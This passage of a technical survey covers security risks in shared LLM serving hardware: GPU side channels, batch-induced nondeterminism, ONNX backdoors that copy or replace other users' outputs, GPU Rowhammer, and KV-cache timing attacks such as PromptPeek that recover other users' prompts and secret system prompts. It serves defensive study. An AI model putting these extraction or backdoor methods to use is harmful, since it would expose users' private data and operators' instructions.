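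Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They call this the prompt length, but the count includes the answer. Their 20 prompts had 8 to 18 tokens and the answers had 9 to 128, so the estimate mostly reflects the length of the answer. The model, Gemma 3 1B, ran at only about three tokens a second, so an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.4 seconds. At 40 tokens a second, the same timing error would be almost 60 tokens. They also looked for the pattern that appears when the victim's program shuts down after its answer, but a serving engine keeps running between requests.

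NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the connection between the chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack does not require a shared physical NVLink connection. They add that tenants on a machine with several GH200s could still affect one another through the driver and memory management.

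The researchers learned the victim's model, the type of program and a rough length, but no text, so "coarse-grained" is a fair description of what they learned about victims. It does not apply to the covert channels, where the sender chooses what to transmit. A finer attack may also be possible, because the counters keep their values after a program ends and pages of two tenants can fall under the same counter. An attacker could bring a counter close to 256, let the victim run and then count the further reads needed to trigger a move. The researchers put the error of such a count at 5%, but they present this as a future attack.

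They propose dividing the counters among partitions and isolating each partition's use of the driver. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, gives each tenant a separate driver, but it is not yet available for Arm-based machines like the GH200. Those drivers also depend on one manager program on the host, so the delays might reappear there. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, another attack, MIGraine, already works between partitions set up as separate virtual GPUs.

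### Virtual machines on one GPU

Cloud companies also use vGPU without MIG. Each tenant has a virtual machine with a fixed share of the GPU's memory, and the virtual machines take turns on the processors. Jin, Guo and Zhang, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, showed that the TLB, which stores recent address translations, keeps traces of the previous tenant's turn. The attacker fills the TLB with its own entries, waits for the victim's turn and then times its own memory accesses, where a slow access means the victim displaced the entry.

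With this method, they identified websites a person was viewing on a virtual desktop, with up to 91% accuracy, and detected hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2. They did not attack a language model. NVIDIA decided the problem was not a bug, but told them newer GPUs would isolate the translation store better.

### Two separate GPUs in one server

Tenants that each have a whole GPU share nothing inside the chip, but the GPUs in a server still use the same main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, showed that a tenant on one GPU can detect another GPU's use of that memory.

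The attacker's program repeatedly times reads of its own buffer in main memory. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, those writes compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller, the circuit that handles both. The delay depends more on how many different memory pages the victim writes to than on how much data it writes. At a constant 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large region slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes to a small region hardly affected them.

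Song and colleagues attribute this to address translation. A unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses that a GPU uses for main memory, but it stores only a limited number of translations. If the victim touches many pages, the IOMMU must repeatedly look up addresses in tables that are also held in main memory. The signal vanished when the researchers switched translation off and returned when they switched it back on. They did not observe the lookups directly, so some other effect of disabling translation could be responsible. The role of the memory controller is clearer. On a server with two processors, a victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to a typical read, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on the other controller.

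This is a much slower covert channel than the ones between partitions. Two programs exchanged 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error, and later runs at that speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong.

The researchers then spied on language models that kept part of their data in main memory because the GPU had limited space. Such a model writes to main memory for as long as it is generating, so a longer answer causes a longer disturbance. The rank correlation between estimated and true lengths was as high as 0.99 when the researchers set the answer lengths, but fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when generation ended without a set length. A high rank correlation means that the attacker could put answers in almost the right order of length, not that it knew the number of tokens.

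These figures leave out failed attempts. The attacker first has to find where each request begins and ends, and with the three larger models this worked for only six of nine newly started victims. The detector merged requests that were a second or less apart. A coding agent's requests often follow one another within two seconds, so many of them could be merged. When requests ran two at a time, the detector found only two periods of activity for sixty requests.

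The attacker could sometimes also tell that a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. Balanced accuracy reached 0.955 on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On the 14-billion-parameter version, it was 0.65 and 0.82 for two victims, and the attack failed on a third. The attack was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral-7B, the attacker had no refusal signal to detect, because the model answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

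Many serving systems move the KV caches of paused sessions to main memory, which might seem to expose them to this attack. Song and colleagues tried to provoke a leak in vLLM with LMCache, a program that does this. A detection score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Victim | Writes to main memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, with part of the model's weights in main memory | about 6 GB/s, almost continuous | length correlation 0.996 |
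| vLLM with LMCache, mostly cache hits | short bursts | detection 0.497 |
| vLLM with LMCache, 48 requests at once | short bursts, up to 8.47 GB/s | detection 0.495 |
| vLLM with LMCache, small memory pool | about 1 GB/s, continuous | detection 0.496 |

The attacker could not even tell whether vLLM was busy. This is likely because LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and then pauses, which keeps the average load on memory low. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the researchers found no leak below an average of about 2 GB per second. The SGLang test ran on a different server, so comparing it with the vLLM test does not prove that the bursts explain the difference. An operator with slower memory or heavier cache traffic could get a different result.

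Placing tenants on separate memory controllers almost removes the signal. A victim can also keep writing to a constant amount of memory, about 256 MB, which reduced a retrained attacker's balanced accuracy from 96% to chance. Song and colleagues have not measured how much either defence reduces performance.

As in the time-slicing experiments, the attacker always ran its own code on a GPU, as a customer who rents a partition or a GPU from a cloud company normally can. None of the covert-channel tests used a sender that could only submit text to a serving engine.

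### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing mainly defends against the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how it works. The hardware sets up a protected area, or enclave, whose memory even the server's operating system cannot read. It also produces a signed statement of which code is running there, so a customer can check the code before sending data. A GPU that supports this, such as the H100, receives encrypted data, decrypts it in its own protected memory and encrypts the results before they leave. If software on the CPU has to handle the unencrypted data first, that software must also run in an enclave.

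This protects prompts, answers and model weights from a dishonest administrator or a compromised operating system, but it does not hide how long the work takes. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) list timing, competition for caches and memory bus traffic among the signals that can still leak. For agents, they add the pattern of the work, such as which tool an agent called, when it delegated a task and how many rounds the task took.

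Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which confidential computing reduced the H100's throughput by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches. NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022, so these results may not hold for newer chips.

Enclaves switch off the GPU's performance counters, which blocks attacks that read them, but the attacks by Gu and colleagues and by Song and colleagues need only a clock. NVIDIA plans to support enclaves that each occupy one MIG partition, and it describes cache attacks as mitigated in its confidential computing design. Gu and colleagues could not test whether the barriers still cross between partitions in that setup because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for it. The host-memory channel might become weaker in an enclave. Song and colleagues, who did not test one, saw no signal when data passed through an intermediate buffer, and an encrypted buffer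 is one way to move data between a CPU enclave and a GPU.

An enclave also does not separate the sessions inside it. If an operator puts a serving engine in one, the host can no longer read the sessions' data, but the engine still decrypts all of it and processes it in shared batches. Separating tenants this way would require an enclave and an engine for each tenant.

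## Experiments on how sessions change each other's speed, answers and memory

The attacks described so far need a hostile program on the victim's server. Inside a serving engine, however, an ordinary request can slow another session down or change the rounding in its answer, even by accident. Redirecting or corrupting another session's data is harder. In the experiments below, the attacker needed either a tampered model or a program running on the GPU.

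### Waiting behind long prompts

A request can be delayed in a queue before the engine starts processing it. Chang and colleagues measured this effect on an embedding service, which turns text into lists of numbers for search, with short queries and long documents sharing one queue. A query took 5.6 milliseconds on average without the documents, 40 milliseconds when documents arrived at 106,000 tokens a second, and 200 milliseconds at 128,000. That 21% increase in document traffic made queries take five times as long, which is typical of a queue when the server is close to its limit.

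An embedding service doesn't write answers token by token, so these numbers do not carry over to a language model, but long prompts cause queues in language model serving too. Under the default rules that Sun and Xiao describe, an engine with a budget of 2,048 tokens per step needs at least 49 steps to read a 100,000-token prompt. A request that arrives just after that prompt gets no share of the budget until the last step. Contexts of that length are normal for coding agents, but the engine can usually skip most of the reading because it still has the session's KV cache. If the cache has expired, the requests behind that session wait for the whole prefill.

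An engine could instead take short prompts first. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Inference without Interference*, sorting requests by prompt length within groups of 16, and the average wait before prefill fell by 7.8%. They sorted within groups because a long prompt might otherwise wait indefinitely while short ones kept arriving.

### Slowdown inside a shared step

Sessions in the same batch finish each step together, so the work of one delays all the others. Hu and colleagues measured this delay for different mixtures of work. They counted 512-token prompts as long because that many tokens kept their accelerator's arithmetic units fully busy. Their short prompts had about 18 tokens.

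| Request measured | Other work in the batch | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 7 short prompts | about 2 times |
| Short prompt | 63 short prompts | about 8 times |
| Short prompt | long prompts | more than 10 times |
| Long prompt | short prompts | about 3 times |
| Session in decode | one long prompt | about 5 times per token |
| Short or long prompt | more than 7 sessions in decode | up to about 2.5 times |

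Most engines have since started splitting long prompts into pieces. This keeps any single step from becoming very long, but a session in decode still shares many steps with those pieces.

Hu and colleagues also proposed running prefill and decode on separate accelerators. On a mixed workload, their system cut the average time to the first token by 85% and the average completion time by 50%, compared with vLLM at that time. The gain was marginal when both prompts and answers were long. They emulated the network between the accelerators.

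Separating the two phases does not stop sessions in decode from slowing each other. Chang and colleagues ran one session with a 10,000-token context and added sessions with 128,000-token contexts to its batch. The short session took 8.01 milliseconds per token alone, 11.08 with one long neighbour and 14.39 with two, an increase of 80% over running alone. Each neighbour added a little over 3 milliseconds. The formula for step time in the first section predicts a steady increase like this, because the chip has to read every session's cache at each step.

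In another of their tests, an agent that operates a desktop computer slowed from 7 to 30 milliseconds per token when the batch size rose from one to four. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the desktop at a batch size of one, but the model was the slowest part at four.

Separate programs on one GPU also slow each other when they run at the same time. In *Strait*, Zhao and Georgantas (2026) ran an image-recognition model alongside a text model on an NVIDIA L4. In one case the image model took more than 3.6 times as long as it did alone, even though it had the higher priority, and with a lighter workload beside it, it took 1.79 times as long. GPU priority settings influence which work starts first, but work already running continues to occupy the chip. The paper's scheduler therefore predicts the slowdown before it starts a batch, which reduced missed deadlines for high-priority work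 by 1 to 11 percentage points. These were small models, and the figures may be quite different for a large language model.

An agent's tools can also compete with each other. When Chang and colleagues ran eight coding sandboxes on a shared pool of 128 processor cores, a task took 66 seconds on average, compared with 54 seconds when each sandbox had 16 cores reserved for it.

### Why other sessions can change an answer

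Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A language model computes many long sums of this kind. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the model's answers vary because the batch varies. It rejected the common explanation that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. The usual routines for running a language model do not depend on which core finishes first, and they give exactly the same result every time for the same batch.

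Batch size affects how a GPU kernel divides its work. In a large batch, each core can compute one session's whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. Splitting a sum changes how its terms are grouped, which changes the rounding. A session can't control this because its batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

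Other sessions can also affect where the engine cuts a long prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens and a step that holds 8,192. The engine fits the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second into the step. If the first prompt were shorter, the cut in the second would fall later. The attention kernel, which combines information from different tokens, would then group the second prompt's tokens differently.

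### How often answers change

The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. In greedy decoding, the engine always picks the token with the highest score, so there is no deliberate randomness. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, used greedy decoding to test the effect of batching. They gave 500 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in vLLM, first one at a time and then in batches of 50, with the same weights and the 16-bit number format BF16. The largest change in any logit for each question averaged 0.28, and the first token of the answer changed for five questions, or 1.0%.

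Such a small change can alter which token is chosen only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. If no logit moves by more than 0.28, the gap between them can shrink by at most 0.56. The median gap in Wu and Xu's questions was 2.31. They also compared five 16-bit configurations with a 32-bit version, and every changed token came from the 39 questions where the gap was below 0.25.

Wu and Xu measured only the first token, and half of their prompts had 40 tokens or fewer. Agents have much longer contexts and write many tokens per run, and one changed token alters the text the model continues from. Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times to write 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman, using greedy decoding, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,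 New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that nondeterminism is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A small rounding difference early in the chain can change the reasoning that follows and affect the accuracy of the answer.

None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could choose traffic that forces a particular change. But accidental changes already matter for testing because, as Wu and Xu point out, an evaluation that runs one prompt at a time measures a slightly different model from the one that serves batched requests. An agent that is nearly as likely to refuse a request as to comply could refuse in the test and comply in service.

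### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to compute every sum in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Kernels that do this are called batch-invariant. Only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention need new kernels. The simplest method for matrix multiplication is to use one configuration for all batch sizes, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

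Attention is harder because the kernel has to split a long context among cores to be fast. A standard kernel chooses the number of pieces according to how much other work there is, so it might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, it always divides those tokens into three full pieces and one of 232. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with its new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

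Batch-invariant inference was slower. A test of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with a better attention kernel. LMSYS added the method to SGLang later that month and measured an average slowdown of 34%. LMSYS also changed SGLang to split prompts only at fixed positions. In one test, 50 trials with ordinary settings produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

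The mode can let one session slow down the others. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one request that needed deterministic output joined a batch. The whole batch had to switch to the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

Later proposals keep the fast kernels and hold the shape of the batch constant, so that the engine does not change how it divides the sums. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding. The only remaining requirement is that the kernels give a request the same result at every position in the batch. Many fast kernels already do, and *CoRun* replaces or disables those that don't. *BlockLock* (2026) compared a fixed batch shape with vLLM's batch-invariant mode in batches of four. The batch-invariant mode more than doubled latency, whereas the fixed shape increased it by 5.4% to 6.9%. A production batch may hold many more sessions, and its size changes constantly, so the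 slowdown from keeping its shape fixed could be different.

Replacing individual kernels may also not be enough. *Detent* (2026) points out that the software often chooses a kernel, or the settings for one, based on batch size. Even if each kernel adds in a fixed order, that choice can still depend on other sessions.

Support for the method has grown since 2025. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation listed only NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200. By late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* also covered NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel chips, with a long list of tested models. It still described the feature as beta, and an operator has to switch it on, so by default a session's answer in vLLM can still depend on the batch.

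### Competition for experts

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their experts, can have a larger version of this problem. In some designs, each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch to keep the work evenly divided. When too many tokens are routed to the same expert, some skip it or go to another. Because the limit applies to the whole batch, one request's tokens can displace another's. This changes the second request's computation, which can change its answer more than rounding does.

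With "expert choice" routing, tokens from all the requests in a batch compete directly, because each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, by Hayes and colleagues and by Yona and colleagues, which showed that such models do not keep the requests in a batch separate. The effect can also leak a user's data, though Küchler and colleagues call the leak inefficient.

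Whether current engines still behave this way depends on how they route tokens. vLLM has tested its batch-invariant mode on several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions, but they do not prevent a token from losing its place at a full expert. If vLLM limited the number of places at each expert, crowded batches should have failed the tests. This suggests that vLLM sets no such limit, but its documentation does not describe how heavily the tests loaded individual experts. The list of tested models also covers only those with public weights, and customers of a closed model usually cannot find out how it routes tokens.

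### Backdoors that connect requests in a batch

Küchler and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a model before an operator installs it can deliberately connect requests. Operators often download models from public collections, where other people have converted them to new formats or modified them. The researchers used ONNX, a file format that stores a model as a graph of operations, and added a few operations that have no effect until a request begins with a secret trigger phrase. The added operations detect the phrase by summing some of the values that the model stores for the start of the prompt and comparing the total with a fixed number.

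The attacker then sends a request with the trigger and waits for it to share a batch with another user's request. One version of the backdoor copies the other user's output to the attacker, and another replaces that output with the attacker's. Both work whenever the trigger fires, because they copy memory from one place in the batch to another.

A third version pushes the model's internal state for the other user in a chosen direction. The researchers used it to make the model repeat the user's question before answering, so an attacker who also copied the output would get both the question and the answer. In tests with 100 texts, the best settings made three small models repeat the question 88%, 99% and 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. An attacker cannot normally choose who shares the batch, so spying on a particular person would be difficult.

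Küchler and colleagues proposed a check for such backdoors that an operator can run before installing a model. It numbers each request in a batch and follows these numbers through every operation in the graph. For each value, the checker stores only the lowest and highest number of the requests that could have influenced it. If a value depends on request 2 alone, both are 2. If the model combines it with a value from request 5, the pair becomes 2 and 5, and no later operation can make the two equal again. The model passes if every part of the output depends only on the request it belongs to, a property called noninterference.

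The researchers ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a large public collection. They proved that 361 were free of such connections, found connections in 269, and could do neither for the remaining 1,050. The connections they found were accidental rather than deliberate backdoors. All 269 models used an operation that converts numbers to a more compact format and sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the entire batch, so one request with an extreme value makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit.

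Each proof holds only for one set of input sizes, so an operator would have to repeat the check for every size in use. The check covers only the model's graph, not timing, and relies on the serving software to give each request its own KV cache and return each answer to the right user. Engines such as vLLM normally run models as PyTorch code, not ONNX files, so an operator could not apply the checker directly.

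### Bit flips in GPU memory

A program can also damage data that it has no permission to touch. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware renews every row many times a second. Each time a program opens a row, it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows, and opening the same row thousands of times before the next renewal may flip a bit in one of them. This attack, called Rowhammer, has worked on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

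*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly opening nearby rows, on a discrete graphics card. The card was an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attack had to open a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes. The memory has a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank, or section, of the memory, so the researchers got around it by opening 17 or more rows in turn. They attacked four banks and found eight bits they could flip.

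They then used these flips against image-recognition models on a time-sliced GPU. The attacker first found a vulnerable bit in its own memory and released that memory. The memory manager in the test gave released memory to the next program that requested memory, so part of the victim's model was stored in memory containing the vulnerable bit. The attacker then hammered the nearby rows.

The damage depended on which bit flipped. Flips in the less important digits of a weight made almost no difference. A 16-bit weight has an exponent, which sets its magnitude, and flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Destroying almost all of a model's accuracy took eight attempts on average, with the model in a slightly different position in memory each time.

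The researchers did not test a language model. In a serving engine, all sessions use the same copy of the weights, so a damaging bit flip in the weights could spoil every session's answers, including those of an agent meant to check another's work.

Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, which uses a different type of memory (HBM), or on a laptop RTX 3080. They expect MIG to block the attack because it gives each partition separate memory channels, so the attacker's rows are never near the victim's.

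Later attacks targeted the page tables, which record where each program's data is in GPU memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how a single bit flip can redirect an entry so that the attacker's program can edit its own page table, and then read and write any data on the GPU, including other tenants' data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPUBreach attack can also take control of the whole server, even with the IOMMU, the server's address-translation unit, switched on. GeForge (2026), another page-table attack, also took control of the server. It worked on an A6000 with about two bit flips per bank, but only with the IOMMU switched off.

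### How much error correction helps

NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory (ECC) against these attacks. It stores extra bits with the data so the GPU can repair one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. On the A6000, an operator has to switch it on. In the *GPUHammer* tests, ECC took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. ECC stopped *GPUHammer*, GeForge and the other early attacks, which flipped too few bits for two to fall in the same group.

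*GPUThor* produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. Earlier attacks spent as much time opening decoy rows, which divert the built-in defence, as opening the rows that did the damage. Lin and colleagues found that the defence acts less often than people had assumed, so they could concentrate on the damaging rows in between.

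With error correction on, the researchers attacked four memory banks of the same card and caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair. Each error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. An attacker could cause about one an hour, and they estimate this would keep a cloud server out of service for five and a half hours a day.

They also found one group with three flipped bits. The hardware treated this as a single-bit error, changed a fourth bit and kept running. The researchers used the resulting corruption to take control of the server with the IOMMU on. Preparation took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. They had the GPU to themselves, and other tenants' work could make it harder to place the page tables correctly. Error correction on these cards therefore makes an attack slower and easier to notice but does not rule it out.

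*GPUThor* worked on all four models of NVIDIA's A4000 to A6000 workstation cards that the researchers tried. It produced no flips on the newer cards they tested or on those with HBM, the type of memory in data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100. Like the attacks in the previous two sections, it requires the attacker to run a program on the GPU.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine an error they cannot repair to the program that triggered it, so other tenants' programs keep running. Such an error could still stop every session inside one serving engine.

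## Experiments that recover prompts from a shared cache

When all tenants share a KV cache, an ordinary customer can learn about other sessions without running a program on the provider's GPU. A cache hit makes the first token arrive sooner, so an attacker can send a guess at the opening of someone else's prompt and time the first token to find out whether the guess was right.

### How a fast first token reveals a text

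The time saved grows with the length of the match. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the saving for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. Processing one prompt token takes at least 0.045 milliseconds, while loading its keys and values from the cache takes about 0.00035 milliseconds. Reusing 2,000 tokens would therefore save about 90 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. Reusing one token saves so little that ordinary variation can hide it, so the attacker has to measure several times. The strength of the signal also depends on the model's size, the load and the hardware, according to *CacheSolidarity* (2026).

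*Mirage* describes a typical probe as opening text that the attacker already knows, a guess at what comes next, and optional filler. A correct guess lets the engine reuse slightly more of the victim's cache. The attacker then adds that guess to the known text and guesses the next piece.

Recovering a prompt piece by piece takes far fewer guesses than guessing it all at once. Suppose a form has four fields with ten possible values each. Guessing the whole form at once could take 10,000 attempts, but guessing one field at a time takes at most 40.

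Probing also changes the cache, because the engine stores the attacker's guess. If the attacker sends the same guess again, the answer comes quickly whether or not the victim sent that text. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) therefore allows for only one clean test of each guess until the engine drops it from the cache.

### Confirming that someone sent a known document

An attacker who already has a document may want to know whether someone else is working on it. For example, a law firm's use of a file could reveal its role in a lawsuit or merger. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find this out, using a document summariser they built on DeepSeek's commercial service. The summariser sent all its users' requests through one account, so the users shared a cache.

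The attacker had a list of 200 documents, half of which the victim had uploaded. The attacker sent each document once and counted a first token within two seconds as a hit. This was right 89% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%. A real victim might have uploaded only one of the 200 documents, and the same false positive rate would then produce about ten false alarms.

### PromptPeek and the order of service

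Extracting a text that the attacker does not know is harder. In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues described an attack called PromptPeek, in which the attacker observes the order in which the engine answers requests. They ran Llama2-13B on one A100 GPU, using SGLang with a scheduling rule called longest prefix match, which serves the waiting requests with the longest cached openings first.

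Suppose the victim's prompt is "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are":

1. A language model on the attacker's own computer proposes likely next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests that end in an unlikely token, "Imagine you are %", then the three guesses, then more dummies. The first dummies fill the running batch, so the rest have to wait.
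3. The engine now has both the victim's prompt and the dummy text in its cache. The waiting dummies and the guess "an" each match four tokens, while "a" and "the" match only three.
4. The engine therefore answers "an" between the two groups of dummies and leaves the wrong guesses until last.

The attacker needs no access beyond an ordinary account, but must know the model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the engine's rules for scheduling and clearing the cache. Wu and colleagues also let the attacker use the victim's model to generate guesses. They tested the attack on three collections of prompts, first with an attacker who knew nothing about the prompt and then with one who knew the template around the user's input.

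| Prompts | Fully recovered, nothing known | Guesses per prompt | Input fully recovered, template known | Guesses per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 templates with blanks to fill in | 56 | 4,843 | 170 | 3,115 |
| 153 prompts that assign the model a role | 120 | 1,502 | 151 | 1,234 |
| 1,000 short instructions | 899 | 2,183 | 997 | 948 |

When the attacker knew nothing about the prompts beforehand, PromptPeek fully recovered 1,075 of the 1,333 prompts, or 81%. Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 95%, but this figure averages the rates for the three collections and counts partly recovered prompts. Partial recovery can still be harmful. For example, the attack recovered the user's income and regular expenses from one long budgeting prompt, but not the remaining fields.

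The guess counts in the table exclude dummy requests. In these tests, the attacker sent one guess at a time, and the method calls for more than 16 dummies on each side of a guess, so the total number of requests would be at least 35 times the number of guesses. Sending guesses in larger groups would reduce this overhead.

More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. The attack ends if the attacker cannot guess a token, because each step depends on the text before it. An attacker who knew the template of a body-mass calculator needed 60 guesses to learn a user's sex, age, weight and height.

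The conditions favoured the attacker. The tests in the table had only one other user. In a separate test, the length of the recovered text held steady up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request a second, and then fell sharply because other requests pushed the victim's prompt out of the cache. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud service, where the attacker's requests may go to a different GPU from the victim's. Serving requests in order of arrival, the usual default in current engines, also removes the signal that PromptPeek uses.

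### Extracting text by timing alone

Song and colleagues showed that an attacker can use timing to identify single tokens without relying on the scheduler. They also used SGLang, whose cache could match prompts token by token. One measurement detected 88% of one-token matches with a 10% false positive rate. Combining ten measurements raised detection to 99% and reduced the false positive rate to 0.3%.

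One experiment used this timing test to try to recover a chatbot's secret system prompt. The attacker timed each guess ten times and a known wrong continuation ten times. At an average of 5.57 guesses per token, this took about 111 requests per recovered token, apparently not counting the requests needed to clear old guesses from the cache. For the 100 most successful attempts out of 200 system prompts, the attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, or about half a sentence. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens. The timing test was accurate, so the main limit was the attacker's ability to predict the next token.

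In vLLM, an attacker has to guess a full 16-token block correctly before seeing any difference. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) did this in *InputSnatch*. They ran vLLM 0.6.2 with LLaMA-2 70B on eight A40 GPUs and imitated a medical service that puts a patient's age, sex, disease history, symptoms and other details into a fixed template. The attacker knew the template and had learned from a public collection of conversations with doctors which values tend to occur together, such as which diseases are more likely for a given age and sex.

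The attacker guessed the fields in order and moved to the next one only after a hit. For 800-token prompts, the timing classifier identified the exact number of matching blocks 86% of the time and the matching fields 97% of the time. With no limit on time or requests, the best guessing method recovered the disease history in 67.5% of cases and the whole input in 49%, after an average of about 503,000 attempts.

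Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shadow in the Cache* that blocks make such attacks infeasible. With 100,000 possible tokens, a block of 16 has 10^80 possible contents. That is too many to guess blindly, but *InputSnatch* does not rely on blind guessing because a form has few plausible values. Larger blocks are a serious obstacle to recovering free text. In Song and colleagues' tests, the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49% when a match needed at least four new tokens instead of one.

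Zheng and colleagues also attacked a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns them to anyone who asks a similar question. In 13 areas of law, their probes matched the meaning of users' questions in 43% to 100% of cases. The attack reveals the subject of a question but not its exact wording. The leak comes from software in front of the model, not from the KV cache.

### Why extraction needs the text to stay cached

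To confirm a known document, the attacker needs the victim's text to be in the cache for just one probe. Extracting a prompt takes hundreds or thousands of probes, and the text must stay cached throughout. Wrong guesses use up cache memory, which hastens the text's removal. Although correct guesses keep the recovered part in use, the engine may still drop the unrecovered part.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of limiting the attack to five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and a cache of 250,000 tokens. The method that had been most successful without these limits now recovered the whole input in 9.5% of cases, down from 49%. A simpler statistical method needed fewer guesses and did slightly better, at 12.5%. The disease history comes early in the form, and the first method still recovered it in 62% of cases. A short secret near the start of a prompt is therefore much more likely to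 be recovered than the full text.

A system prompt is easier to attack than another user's message because the attacker can put it back in the cache. In Song and colleagues' experiment, any ordinary message to the chatbot made the server process the secret prompt again, so the attacker could clear the cache, reload the prompt and test another guess. Clearing the cache would also remove another user's private message from it, but the attacker could not reload that message.

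A recovered message may be of limited use because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, their attack cannot link it to a particular person. However, some messages identify their author, for instance by including a name and account number.

### Reading a prompt from the cache itself

Luo and colleagues showed that someone with a copy of the KV cache can recover the original text from it. Their attacker is the company running the service, which has both the cache and the model's weights, but the same methods would work for anyone else who obtained both.

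One method works backward from the cached keys or values to the tokens. In the first layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing each token by fixed weight matrices to get its key and value. If a matrix has an inverse, the attacker can undo the multiplication and look up which token the numbers represent. This method recovered almost all the text from the older LLaMA-7B but failed on most of the newer models tested, whose matrices compress the data and so have no exact inverse.

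The other main method works on newer models too. The attacker runs possible next tokens through a private copy of the model and compares the resulting keys or values with the stolen ones. The right token gives a much closer match than the others. Luo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real conversations from the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. They set the matching thresholds in advance on known text, and the method recovered prompts almost word for word from a single layer of each of five models. It was less reliable when the provider had fine-tuned the model and the attacker had only the original version, and it failed when the attacker used a different model's weights.

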